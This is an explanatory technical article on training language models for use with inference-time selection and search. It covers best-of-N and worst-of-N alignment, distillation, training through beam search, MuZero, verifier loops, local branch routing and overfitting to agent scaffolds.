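The practical algorithm, InfAlign-CTRL, converts scores to ranks (*calibration*), applies a function to the ranks and then runs ordinary reinforcement learning. An answer's rank $u$ is the share of the starting model's answers to the same prompt that score lower, with ties counting half.

Raw scores aren't comparable across prompts, because a score that beats nearly every other answer on one prompt may be mediocre on another. Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 answers to each of ten prompts and found that the relation between score and rank varied from prompt to prompt. To estimate ranks, they sampled 100 answers per training prompt before reinforcement learning began, and this sampling took about 29% of their total training time. By their error bound, 100 samples are enough for every estimated rank for a prompt to be within 0.14 of the true one, on a scale from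 0 to 1, with 95% probability. Typical errors are about 0.05 or less.

On this scale the starting model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt or the reward model (assuming that ties are rare). That makes selection easy to analyse. The best of $N$ independent answers has a rank below $u$ only if all $N$ do, which has probability $u^N$. Differentiating gives the density of the selected answer's rank:

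$$p_{\text{best}}(u) = N u^{N-1}, \qquad p_{\text{worst}}(u) = N(1-u)^{N-1}.$$

The second density follows in the same way, since the worst answer ranks above $u$ only if all $N$ do. Ousherovitch and Tewari's training weight for best-of-N is the first of these densities. The mean rank of the best answer is

$$\int_0^1 u \cdot N u^{N-1}\,du = \frac{N}{N+1},$$

and the mean rank of the worst is $1/(N+1)$. For $N = 4$ these are 0.8 and 0.2. Because a rank is also a probability of winning, the best of four answers beats a single answer from the same model 80% of the time.

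### Which improvements count

To see which curve to apply to the ranks, suppose that the trained model and the starting model each write four answers and the selector compares the best from each side. Improving one answer slightly, from a rank of $u$, changes the result only if two conditions hold. It must be the best of its own four, which has probability $u^3$ while the trained model still resembles the starting model. And the other side's best answer must lie just above it, where the density is $4u^3$. Any of the four answers could be the improved one, so the value of a small improvement is proportional to

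$$4 \cdot u^3 \cdot 4u^3 = 16u^6.$$

For worst-of-4 the same argument gives $16(1-u)^6$. Adding up these values shows how much reward an answer should gain when its rank rises by 0.1:

| Rise in rank | Single answer | Best of 4 | Worst of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.00003 | 0.61 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.00003 |

Turning a terrible answer into a merely bad one barely helps under best-of-4, because the reward model would pick neither. The same is true of improving a good answer under worst-of-4, because the attacker will pick a different one.

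These values hold at the start of training. As the model changes, the chance that an answer is the best of its group also changes, and the ideal curve shifts. Balashankar and colleagues prove that for procedures that depend only on ranks, the win rate and the KL divergence depend on the curve and $\beta$, not on the particular language model or reward model. They could therefore search for good curves on a toy model whose "answers" are numbers between 0 and 1.

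Simple exponential curves worked almost as well as the optimal ones. These were $e^{5u}$ for best-of-2, $e^{10u}$ for best-of-4, $-e^{-5u}$ for worst-of-2, and $-e^{-10u}$ for worst-of-4. With $e^{10u}$, raising $u$ from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the reward about 1,100 times as much as raising it from 0.1 to 0.2.

### Results with PaLM-2

Balashankar and colleagues tested the method on PaLM-2 S, a Google model, after fine-tuning it on answers that people had preferred. They used Anthropic's datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue, with 44,000 and 42,000 training comparisons, and a dataset of Reddit summaries. They compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning on uncalibrated scores, a preference method called IPO, and BOND and BoNBoN, which both train a model to imitate best-of-N.

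At $N = 4$, the method raised the best-of-N win rate over the strongest baseline by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summarization. On harmlessness, it raised the worst-of-N win rate by up to 5%. These are the largest gaps along curves that plot win rate against KL divergence, so the gain at a particular KL penalty might be smaller.

A larger model, PaLM-2 M, judged which answer won. Its choices matched human preferences on 76% to 78% of test pairs, about as often as human raters agree with each other on such tasks. But it was trained on the same datasets as the reward model and belongs to the same family, so the two may make the same errors. A training method that exploited those errors would appear to win. Selection alone can raise the reward model's score without improving the answers. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), the score kept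 rising with $N$ on school mathematics problems while accuracy peaked and then fell.

Part of the gain comes from calibration rather than from anticipating the selection procedure. Training on ranks without the curve beat the baselines on both dialogue datasets and matched them on summaries when no selection was used. A comparison with GRPO, a common algorithm that judges each answer relative to others for the same prompt, separates the two effects better. InfAlign-CTRL and GRPO had similar standard win rates, but InfAlign-CTRL did better under best-of-4. This suggests that the curve also helps, although the comparison used a restricted form of GRPO.

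A curve chosen for one $N$ also worked at others. On helpfulness, $e^{5u}$ was better for best-of-2 and $e^{10u}$ for best-of-4, as the toy model predicted. Both beat the baselines at $N = 2$, 4 and 32, with a larger advantage at 32 than at 4. A developer therefore needs only a rough idea of how many answers the system will sample.

Models trained with the exponential curves also had higher win rates than the baselines under *rewind-and-repeat*, a procedure the curves weren't designed for. In this procedure, the system keeps sampling until an answer passes a threshold, here the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, or until it has tried 32 times. The starting model would need about seven tries on average.

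### Users who retry

Ordinary training can select the less safe of two models. Suppose one model's replies have a safety score of 0.9 95% of the time, but the other 5% are harmful and score 0. A second model's replies are more awkward but always score 0.8. The first model has the higher average score, 0.855 to 0.8. However, a user who tries it ten times has a probability of $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, of getting at least one harmful reply. The worst of its ten replies scores 0.54 on average, compared with 0.8 for the second model.

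Training for worst-of-N uses that second comparison. It suits any setting where the user can retry and one bad reply, such as instructions for making a weapon, is enough to cause harm. Balashankar and colleagues also report an improvement at $N = 32$, where the worst reply has a mean rank of 0.03 among the starting model's answers.

These results are limited evidence of safety. A higher worst-of-N win rate means the model's worst reply beats the starting model's worst reply more often, but both could still be harmful. Calibration can also miss rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in a thousand tries, 100 samples will usually contain none, but a persistent user may still get one. Worst-of-N also assumes independent replies to the same prompt, whereas real attackers can reword their requests.

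Other safety methods focus on the worst outcomes without modelling a user who retries. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) trains on preferences with measures such as *conditional value at risk*, the average over the worst few percent of outcomes. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of a harm score, whereas an earlier method limited only its average. Both would give the 5% of harmful replies in the example more weight than an average does. Worst-of-N has the advantage that its one setting, $N$, is simply the number of tries to prepare for.

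### Imitating the selected answer

Best-of-N distillation instead trains a model to give a single answer that resembles the one a selector would have picked, so deployment needs no selector. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe this kind of fine-tuning as doing the computation for inference during training rather than for every input.

The voice assistant in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) has to start speaking before its answer is complete, so it can't use best-of-N, which needs whole candidates to compare. The researchers instead sampled alternatives to the assistant's weakest turns in advance and trained it to prefer the highest-scoring version to the lowest-scoring one.

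Best-of-N is also an unusually good target to imitate. Gui and colleagues show that it comes very close to the highest win rate possible for single answers at a given KL divergence from the starting model. They put best-of-N's KL divergence at $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.64 for $n = 4$. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that this common formula is an upper bound.

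Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) show in *BOND* that the best-of-N distribution solves an ordinary preference-training problem. When no two answers tie, the reward in that problem is $\log u$, where $u$ is the answer's rank, and the penalty strength is $\beta = 1/(N-1)$. A larger $N$ is therefore equivalent to a weaker penalty.

The logarithm is steepest at low ranks. A rise in rank from 0.1 to 0.2 increases it by 0.69, while a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it by only 0.12. Distillation therefore mainly teaches a model to avoid bad answers, whereas training for use *with* best-of-N mainly teaches it to produce excellent ones. This makes sense because a distilled model has no selector to remove its bad answers.

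BOND trains the model to imitate answers that won a best-of-N selection, which keeps its answers varied. At the same time, it applies reinforcement learning with the log-rank reward, which concentrates the model's answers on good ones. In a summarization test, combining the two matched the best-of-N distribution better overall than either method alone.

Sampling large groups throughout training would take a lot of compute, so Sessa and colleagues build up to a large $N$ in small steps. The best of two best-of-2 answers is the best of four original answers, so ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 would amount to best-of-1,024. In their practical version, each step draws one answer from the model and two from a slowly updated copy of it. Training teaches the model to imitate the better of the copy's two answers and penalizes the model's own answer if it scores below both. Google used this algorithm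 for several open models, including Gemma 1.1.

BoNBoN trains on the best and the worst of each group of samples, so the model learns both what to imitate and what to avoid. Gui and colleagues report that, with groups of eight, it reached higher win rates than other preference methods for the same amount of unwanted change, such as longer replies.

A calculation on the rank scale shows how far the two aims diverge. Take a model that imitates best-of-4 perfectly, and compare it with a "top-heavy" model that puts 43% of its probability on the top 5% of the starting model's answers and keeps the rest in their original proportions. Both have a KL divergence of about 0.64 from the starting model. Their win rates against it are:

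| Answers from each model | Perfect imitation of best-of-4 | Top-heavy model |
|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 69% |
| Best of 4 | 80% | 87% |
| Worst of 4 | 95% | 64% |

The top-heavy model is the better choice if a selector will pick from four answers, and the worse one in the other two cases. It still often gives poor answers, which matters little when a selector can discard them but a lot when an attacker keeps trying. Imitating best-of-4 also prepares a model well for worst-of-4, because it removes most of the worst answers. In toy simulations by Balashankar and colleagues, the logarithm likewise did better than untransformed ranks for worst-of-N and worse for best-of-N, though neither was the best available curve.

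In practice, distillation falls somewhat short of perfect imitation. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024), the distilled model was almost, but not quite, as effective as best-of-N on a controlled text-generation task.

The gap can be much wider in robot control, where the candidates are actions rather than texts. *Generative Value Classifier* (2026) compared best-of-N selection with a policy trained to produce a high-value action in one step. On one manipulation task, the one-step policy eventually matched best-of-N at 96% success, but it learned more slowly. On a harder task, best-of-N reached 91% and no setting of the one-step policy worked. One likely reason is that best-of-N chooses only among actions that resemble the training data, while a policy trained to maximize the value estimate can choose actions that don't. *FASTER* (2026) also found that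 distillation did much worse than a method that kept filtering candidates, and attributed this to the value estimates changing during training, which changed the action to imitate. A language model's reward model usually stays fixed during training, which avoids this problem.

### Beyond one reward and one curve

Ranks also simplify the training step. The ordinary solution contains a normalizing constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This constant is very hard to estimate for raw scores, because rare answers with very high scores can dominate it. Using ranks reduces it to the integral of $e^{\Phi(u)/\beta}$ from 0 to 1, where $\Phi$ is the chosen curve. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this to turn preference training into a regression, in which the model learns to match a known target probability for each answer.

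Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, use the derivative that InfAlign had to avoid. They estimate it at the current policy from eight sampled answers, instead of evaluating it at the unknown best policy, and estimate it again after each training step. This removes three restrictions of InfAlign-CTRL, which handles only best-of-N-type procedures, only win rates and only one reward at a time.

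Having several rewards changes which base policy is best. In the simplest example, an answer is a number between 0 and 1. Half of the users want 0, the other half want 1, and each user's reward is 1 minus the squared distance from the preferred number. Ordinary training always answers 0.5, which gives every user a reward of 0.75. If each user will pick the better of two answers, the best policy spreads its answers evenly over the whole range, and the average reward rises to 0.83. With only one answer per user, that policy would average 0.67.

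Takakura and colleagues found the same pattern in a real model. They trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on helpfulness and harmlessness together, with best-of-4 selection for whichever quality was wanted. They then scored the answers using larger reward models than those used in training. The new method gave better combinations of the two qualities than standard training, which optimizes single answers directly, but only when they used selection.

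Takakura and colleagues' proof that training converges to the best policy covers best-of-N, including weighted combinations of several rewards, but not worst-of-N. Using the method also requires working out how the procedure's output changes when one complete answer becomes more likely. They derive this for best-of-N and for a softened version that favours high scores without always taking the highest. A search that scores and extends partial answers is harder to describe this way, because the selector acts many times before any answer is complete.

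## Can a model be trained inside a step-by-step search?

Yes, and there are three main ways to do it. Developers can smooth the search and differentiate through it, run the search during reinforcement learning and reward its result, or train the model to carry out the search itself.

In all three, the search discards partial answers along the way, so it can lose a correct answer whose first half scores badly. Best-of-N avoids this by comparing only finished answers. Training also changes the scores, and therefore which partial answers the search keeps.

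### Tuning a translation system

Machine translation systems of the early 2000s scored each candidate translation with a weighted sum of features, such as how fluent it was. A program called a decoder searched for the translation with the highest score. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) chose the weights that minimized errors in the translations the decoder returned.

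Suppose the decoder has listed three translations of a sentence, and only one weight, $\lambda$, still has to be set:

| Translation | Score | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| A | $4$ | 3 |
| B | $2 + \lambda$ | 1 |
| C | $-1 + 2\lambda$ | 2 |

A scores highest when $\lambda$ is below 2, B when it is between 2 and 3, and C when it is above 3. As $\lambda$ rises, the number of wrong words jumps from 3 to 1 and then to 2, and it is constant in between, so gradient descent would have no slope to follow. With a single weight, however, a program can calculate exactly where the jumps are, add up the errors over all sentences and pick the interval with the fewest errors. Och's method repeats this along one direction in the space of weights at a time.

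Once the weights change, the decoder may find translations that aren't on the list. The method therefore runs the decoder again, adds any new translations and repeats until none appear. *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (Macherey, Och and colleagues, 2008) replaced the lists with lattices, which store far more alternatives compactly. *Direct Error Rate Minimization for Statistical Machine Translation* (Chung and Galley) put the decoder inside the minimizer, so that every comparison used the true error rate. This also made it possible to tune search settings, such as how far the decoder may move words.

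### A soft version of "keep the top k"

Searching along one direction at a time works for a few weights but not for a neural network with millions. Neural translation systems generate one word at a time, often with *beam search*, which extends each of $k$ partial translations with every possible next word and keeps the $k$ extensions with the highest total scores. With $k = 1$ this is called greedy decoding.

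Standard training ignores the beam and simply makes the correct next word more probable, given the correct words before it. Goyal, Neubig and colleagues (2017), in *A Continuous Relaxation of Beam Search for End-to-end Training*, instead trained on the errors in the beam search's output. To get a slope, they replaced the hard choice of the top $k$ with weights. If $s_j$ is the score of candidate $j$ and $m_i$ is the $i$-th highest score, then slot $i$ of the beam gives candidate $j$ the weight

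$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{-\alpha(s_j - m_i)^2}}{\sum_{j'} e^{-\alpha(s_{j'} - m_i)^2}}.$$

A candidate gets a large weight in slot $i$ if its score is close to the $i$-th highest. For three candidates with scores of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 and a beam of two, the weights are:

| | Score 2 | Score 1.5 | Score 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First slot, $\alpha = 1$ | 53% | 41% | 6% |
| First slot, $\alpha = 10$ | 92% | 8% | 0% |
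| Second slot, $\alpha = 1$ | 36% | 47% | 17% |
| Second slot, $\alpha = 10$ | 8% | 92% | 0% |

Each slot then holds a blend of candidates. The network uses these weights to average the candidates' word representations and the internal states of the partial outputs they extend, then continues from the result. It averages the candidates' errors in the same way. At the end, the loss is an average over the slots, weighted towards the one with the highest score. Every operation is smooth, so gradients can pass from the final errors back through each selection.

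A small $\alpha$ gives useful gradients, but the search then differs from the real one. Raising $\alpha$ brings the search closer to the real one but also brings back the flat regions and sudden jumps. Goyal and colleagues started with a small value and raised it during training. The quadratic penalty in decision-focused learning involves a similar compromise.

They tested the method with a beam of three on two labelling tasks. Supertagging assigns each word one of 1,284 grammatical categories and is scored by accuracy. Entity recognition finds names in German text and is scored by F1, which combines precision and recall.

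| Training | Decoding | Supertagging | Entity recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | greedy | 80.4 | 54.9 |
| Ordinary | beam | 82.4 | 51.3 |
| Soft beam, $\alpha$ fixed at 1 | beam | 82.7 | 54.1 |
| Soft beam, $\alpha$ raised | beam | 85.8 | 56.2 |
| Soft beam with margin loss, $\alpha$ raised | beam | 83.5 | 46.0 |

Beam search made the ordinary entity model worse, but training through the beam more than reversed the decline. This training took about $k$ times as long as usual, and it was stable only when the models had first been trained in the ordinary way.

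The margin loss in the last row compares the score of the correct output with the score of the strongest rival the search finds. Training can lower this loss by improving the scores or by making strong rivals harder for the search to find. Goyal and colleagues think the second effect is why the entity recognition score fell to 46.0. Training through an imperfect search can therefore make the search worse if the loss depends on which outputs the search misses.

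In *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization*, Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2019) applied the soft beam to German–English translation. It raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 27.6 to 29.3. In supertagging, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 83.9% for a model that couldn't see the words after the one it was labelling, but only from 93.3% to 93.8% for a model that saw the whole sentence. They suggest that the stronger model had little to gain because greedy decoding was already close to an exact search.

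They also found that the form of the scores matters. A language model's next-word probabilities always add up to one, so even a bad partial translation has some continuations that score well and can take places in the beam. Without that constraint, training can lower the scores of all the bad translation's continuations. But removing the constraint from an ordinary translation model before the soft-beam training lowered BLEU from 27.6 to 26.2. Removing it helped only when the starting model's raw scores already added up to roughly one, and BLEU then rose from 26.6 to 29.3.

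### MuZero

MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learns a model of its environment that predicts only what its search needs. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, did not give it the rules of any game, so it had to learn to predict the consequences of a move. Earlier systems often tried to predict the entire next screen, including details that don't affect the score. MuZero turns the current position into an internal state, updates that state for each imagined move and predicts three things from it: the immediate reward, the *value* (the expected future reward) and the *policy* (a probability for each possible next move).

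The planner uses these predictions in a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible sequences of moves one at a time. At each position it follows the move $a$ with the highest

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}.$$

$Q(a)$ is the move's average value so far, $N(a)$ is how many times the search has tried it, $P(a)$ is its probability under the learned policy, and $c$ is a slowly growing factor. The second term favors moves the search has rarely tried. At equal visit counts, a move with a policy probability of 0.5 gets 50 times the bonus of one with a probability of 0.01. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages along the path. The search repeats this 800 times per move in board games and 50 times per move in Atari video games.

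The training loop has four steps:

1. MuZero plays with the search and stores the positions, moves, rewards and visit counts.
2. Training takes a stretch of a stored game, encodes its first position and applies the model for five steps, using the moves that MuZero actually played.
3. At each step, the loss compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted value with the later outcome and the predicted policy with the share of visits that the search gave each move.
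4. Gradient descent updates all parts of the network together, and MuZero plays more games with the new version.

Apart from a penalty on large weights, the loss for a stretch that starts at time $t$ is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\Big],$$

where $r^k$, $v^k$ and $p^k$ are the predicted reward, value and policy after $k$ steps, and $u$, $z$ and $\pi$ are their targets. No term requires the internal state to resemble the real board. Gradients pass through the model's five steps but not through the tree search, which only supplies targets. The policy learns to imitate the search, and the next search starts from a better policy.

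MuZero played Go slightly better than its predecessor AlphaZero, even though only AlphaZero was given the rules. It also beat R2D2, the best earlier system that learned without a model, in 42 of 57 Atari games. In Go, its play kept improving as search time grew to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. In Atari, extra search helped only a little and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. The policy did well there even without search, so it had probably learned much of what search would have added.

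### Where MuZero's model is accurate

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model trained only to predict rewards, values and policies is accurate enough to plan with freely. They used three environments: Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander and the Atari game *Breakout*. They trained 30 agents for each of the first two and 20 for *Breakout*, saving each agent at several stages of training.

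They compared the model's predicted total reward for a sequence of actions with the real total. For the agent's own behaviour, the errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew with the number of steps. The researchers then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

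Next, they used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. Early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The pattern was weaker in *Breakout*, possibly because the test there covered only five steps instead of ten.

These errors limit how far planning can improve the agent. If the model doesn't predict a higher value for a better policy, a deeper search won't find that policy. He et al. showed this by removing the learned policy from the search, so that all actions started out equally likely. Planning with the learned model then failed completely in Lunar Lander and *Breakout*, and worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than with a perfect model. With the learned policy restored, planning improved on the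 policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in *Breakout*.

So the learned policy saves time and also keeps the search near familiar actions, where the model is reliable. This may also explain why MuZero could use so much extra search time in Go, since the longer searches still used the learned policy. An agent can improve a little beyond its current behaviour, collect data there and retrain the model, but it can't safely plan far beyond that behaviour all at once.

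The planning tests probably understate MuZero's abilities, because He and colleagues replaced its value predictions with random play inside the model to isolate the model's contribution. In normal use, search did much better than the policy alone throughout training. The three environments are also small and have no randomness.

### Feedback from a frozen verifier

Few methods so far use tree search to train language models, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) calls its use inside the reinforcement-learning loop a largely open research area. Most of these methods branch at words where the model is uncertain, to get more varied training examples. One of them, TreePO, reuses the computation that branches share, which cuts the compute needed to generate answers by up to 43%.

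A simpler search follows a single line of attempts. The generator writes a solution, and a verifier accepts it or explains what is wrong. The generator then revises the solution until the verifier accepts it or the loop reaches its limit on rounds. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) trained both the generator and the verifier, starting from the open model Qwen3-8B.

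They trained the verifier first. A model often misses the flaw in a plausible wrong solution but can find it when it also sees a correct one, so they trained the verifier to give the same feedback without the correct solution as it would with it.

They then froze the verifier and trained the generator by reinforcement learning inside the loop, a method they call *verifier-in-the-loop training*. The reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, so the generator gets no reward for a wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

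After ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped improving the generator, training it in the loop raised final-round accuracy by a relative 33%. It also raised first-attempt accuracy without a verifier by about 30%. On hard problems, which the original Qwen model solved less than 20% of the time, first-attempt accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. On problems that model had failed in all 32 test attempts, it rose from 10.7% to 14.7%. The same number of extra steps of ordinary reinforcement learning brought no gain.

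The improvement in first attempts is surprising, because the generator could have relied on the verifier to correct its mistakes. One likely reason is that feedback leads to correct answers on problems where ordinary training rarely finds any. The quality of the feedback seems less important for first attempts. When the generator checked its own work during training, average first-attempt accuracy on the two sets rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% with the trained verifier. After 20 rounds the gap was wider, with 39.4% for self-checking and 43.3% for the trained verifier.

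Wu and Raghunathan also compared revising an answer with drawing new samples and letting the verifier choose, using the same number of attempts. Revision worked better for the original model and the one trained in the loop, but not for the model trained only with ordinary reinforcement learning, which had never learned to use feedback. These results come from one model size and mathematics problems with checkable answers, so they may not carry over to open-ended tasks.

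### Looking one word ahead

*Efficient and Trainable Language Model Test-Time Scaling via Local Branch Routing* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes *local branch routing*, which runs a small search each time the model chooses a token (a word or part of a word). The model samples three candidates for the next token and processes each one. A small network called a router compares the resulting internal states and picks a candidate. The system discards the other branches and repeats the process from the chosen one. A deeper version also samples three continuations of each candidate before the router chooses, and reuses the surviving branch at the next step.

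The router helps because the model's internal state after a candidate can indicate where that candidate leads. Yin and colleagues tested this on an artificial task of writing a path through a network to a target. Local branch routing reached the target in 96.7% of cases, versus 91.4% for ordinary step-by-step generation. The state after a correct candidate predicted the target much better than the state before the choice.

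The search is also easy to train, because only two of its operations are random: sampling new tokens and choosing a branch. Both have known probabilities, so the probability of the whole search, $\mathcal{F}$, is a simple product:

$$\log p(\mathcal{F}) = \sum_{\text{new tokens}} \log \pi(\text{token}) + \sum_{\text{choices}} \log \rho(\text{branch}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model and $\rho$ is the router. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then make successful searches more likely by updating the model and the router together. A token counts only once, when the model samples it, even if its branch remains in use for several steps.

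The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger R1. The soft-token method averages the candidates into one token, much as the soft beam does.

| Method, with reinforcement learning | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 37.7% | 63.5% |
| Soft tokens | 41.6% | 69.6% |
| Local branch routing | 46.1% | 70.0% |
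| Local branch routing, deeper version | 49.2% | 71.7% |

Both measures improved, whereas pass@1 falls in most pass@k training. However, local branch routing evaluates up to three new tokens per step, and the deeper version up to nine, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation. Yin and colleagues point out that such a short lookahead can't replace long-range planning. The model and the router also adapted to each other during training, and both became more confident in their choices.

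### Moving the search into the model

The third approach trains the model on records of whole searches. In *tree-structured language modeling* (TSLM; Kim, Doo and Seo, 2026), the model lists several possible next steps and marks each as worth expanding, a dead end or the goal. A simple program copies each promising step into a separate context, where the model expands it. Each branch contains only the steps that led to it and the alternatives listed before it, so failed attempts in other branches don't clutter the context.

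The training data are complete search trees, including the dead ends. For puzzles, a program can generate these trees from the rules. For word problems, Kim and colleagues had a language model propose branches and added a known correct solution to each tree. They compared several methods, mostly on Llama-3-8B:

| Method | Game of 24 | 10×10 grids | 20×20 grids | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
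| Trained on correct solutions only | 17.0% | 78.2% | 33.0% | 55.8% |
| Trained on searches written as one long text | 47.0% | 99.7% | 81.1% | 55.9% |
| External tree search, best of 100 | 32.0% | 95.0% | 42.7% | 62.3% |
| Tree-structured model | 100% | 100% | 91.5% | 61.6% |

In the Game of 24, the player has to make 24 from four numbers. The grid tasks require finding the shortest path around obstacles. The models trained only on grids up to 10×10. The external search counts as correct if any of its first 100 finished branches is correct.

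The 100% is less impressive than it looks, because the tree-structured model can explore many branches before giving its single answer, and a short conventional program can solve the Game of 24 exactly. The second row is a fairer comparison because that model also learned from whole searches. Keeping the branches separate more than doubled accuracy on the Game of 24 and added about 10 points on the larger grids. The tree-structured model also recognised 97 of 100 unsolvable puzzles, while the others almost always invented an answer. On school mathematics, where no program can list every possible step, it did about as well as the external search.

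Models don't always need example trees to learn to search. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that explores a hidden tree while seeing only its immediate surroundings. Reinforcement learning can teach it when to explore and when to backtrack.

### Comparing the three approaches

| Approach | What it needs to know about the search | Training cost | Main source of error |
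|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiating through the search | every step, in a form that can be smoothed | about $k$ times ordinary training for a beam of $k$ | training uses blends that the real search never produces |
| Reinforcement learning around the search | how to run it and score the result | complete runs of the search throughout training | noisy gradients, and any mistakes in the score |
| Absorbing the search | example searches, or a way to generate them | grows with the size of the search tree | the model copies gaps and mistakes in the examples |

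Differentiating through the search shows how each selection affected the final error, which a single reward at the end doesn't. But it requires a loss that adds up over the steps, and a large beam takes a lot of compute. Blending candidates may also lose information that a language model needs. In the comparison by Yin and colleagues, soft tokens did worse than keeping the branches separate, although the soft-token method doesn't gradually sharpen its choices as the soft beam does.

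Training a model to absorb the search suits problems where a program can generate and check the search trees with little compute. Kim and colleagues note that open-ended tasks such as creative writing have no clear dead ends to learn from. MuZero also trains its policy on search results, but it generates its own examples and keeps searching when it plays. Its training targets can therefore improve as it learns, unlike those from a fixed set of example trees.

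Reinforcement learning assumes the least about the search. It can handle even written feedback, which nobody has a formula for. Training the selector as well requires a probability for each of its choices, as in local branch routing. However, every training example requires a full search. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) names compute and reward quality as the two main obstacles to tree search in language models, and warns that with a poor reward, more search can lower accuracy. Reinforcement learning is still the most practical of the three methods for agents, because their scaffolds call outside tools that can't be differentiated.

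## What happens when a model is trained inside one agent scaffold?

The model improves a lot in that scaffold, but part of the improvement can disappear in a different one. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model trained in a single scaffold scored 59.8 out of 100 on general computer tasks in that scaffold, but averaged 48.1 in 18 related scaffolds it had not been trained in. A second copy, trained in 18 scaffolds including the first one, scored 59.6 in that first scaffold and 58.6 in the unseen ones. A developer who tested only in the original scaffold would see almost no difference between the two models.

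### What a scaffold fixes

Bai and colleagues split a scaffold into five components. They wrote a plain version of each and had Claude Opus 4.7 produce two alternatives, which change how the agent works without changing the task.

| Component | Plain version | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | direct rules for the agent | the same rules inside a product description or a story |
| Tool interface | clear names such as "file_editor" | new names, some of them meaningless, plus decoy tools that do nothing |
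| Observations | raw output from the tools | output wrapped in server details or XML-style tags |
| Context management | the full history stays visible | summaries replace all but the last five or three turns |
| Workflow | no set procedure | a compulsory plan, with or without a progress check every three steps |

In the notation used for search and selection, the scaffold is part of the procedure $T$. Reinforcement learning scores each complete run $\tau$ of the model in a scaffold $h$. If $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of training scaffolds, the target is

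$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{h \in \mathcal{H}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\pi,h)}\,[\,r(x,\tau)\,].$$

In single-scaffold training, $\mathcal{H}$ has one member. The training loss leaves out the scaffold's own text, but every choice the model makes depends on that text. The reward therefore can't separate skill at the task from familiarity with the scaffold.

Training through a commercial scaffold takes some engineering, because Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and similar products manage the conversation, start subagents and shorten the history themselves, while most open training software is designed to control those steps. *OpenForge RL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a proxy that replaces the usual model server. The scaffold sends its requests to the proxy, which forwards them to the model in training and records each prompt and reply. When the task ends, every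 recorded pair gets the final reward. The scaffold needs no changes. Each run has its own container on a remote machine.

The recorded tokens can still differ from those the model produced, because scaffolds usually pass text back and forth, and splitting the same text into tokens again can give a different result. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes such mismatches in about 40% of samples on tasks of around 200 turns. Training on them would adjust the probabilities of tokens that the model never wrote, so the team now keeps the original tokens. An audit of the team's early runs also found that about 16% contained a failure of the test environment rather than the model. Some of these failures corrupted the reward, and fixing them made training much more stable.

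### Format, context and control flow

The KwaiKAT Team describes three kinds of overfitting to a scaffold.

A model can overfit to the format of its actions. If it has always used structured function calls, it may keep producing them in a new scaffold that expects commands in a code block, and the software won't be able to read them.

The model can also overfit to the layout of the context. If it has always seen the history in one order, it may do worse in a scaffold that uses a different order.

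A model overfits to *control flow* when it relies on the scaffold to control when it reflects and when it stops. If the training scaffold always prompts the agent to check its work before submitting, the model can succeed without learning to check unprompted, in which case it will skip the check in a scaffold that lacks the prompt.

The team gives no separate measurements for the three, but Bai and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. They had GPT-5.4 rate complete runs on six skills. Training in many scaffolds most improved keeping track of progress, following the required workflow and recovering from errors. Handling unfamiliar tools also improved, while reading tool output improved less. This suggests that overfitting affects much more than formatting, although the ratings depend on one AI judge.

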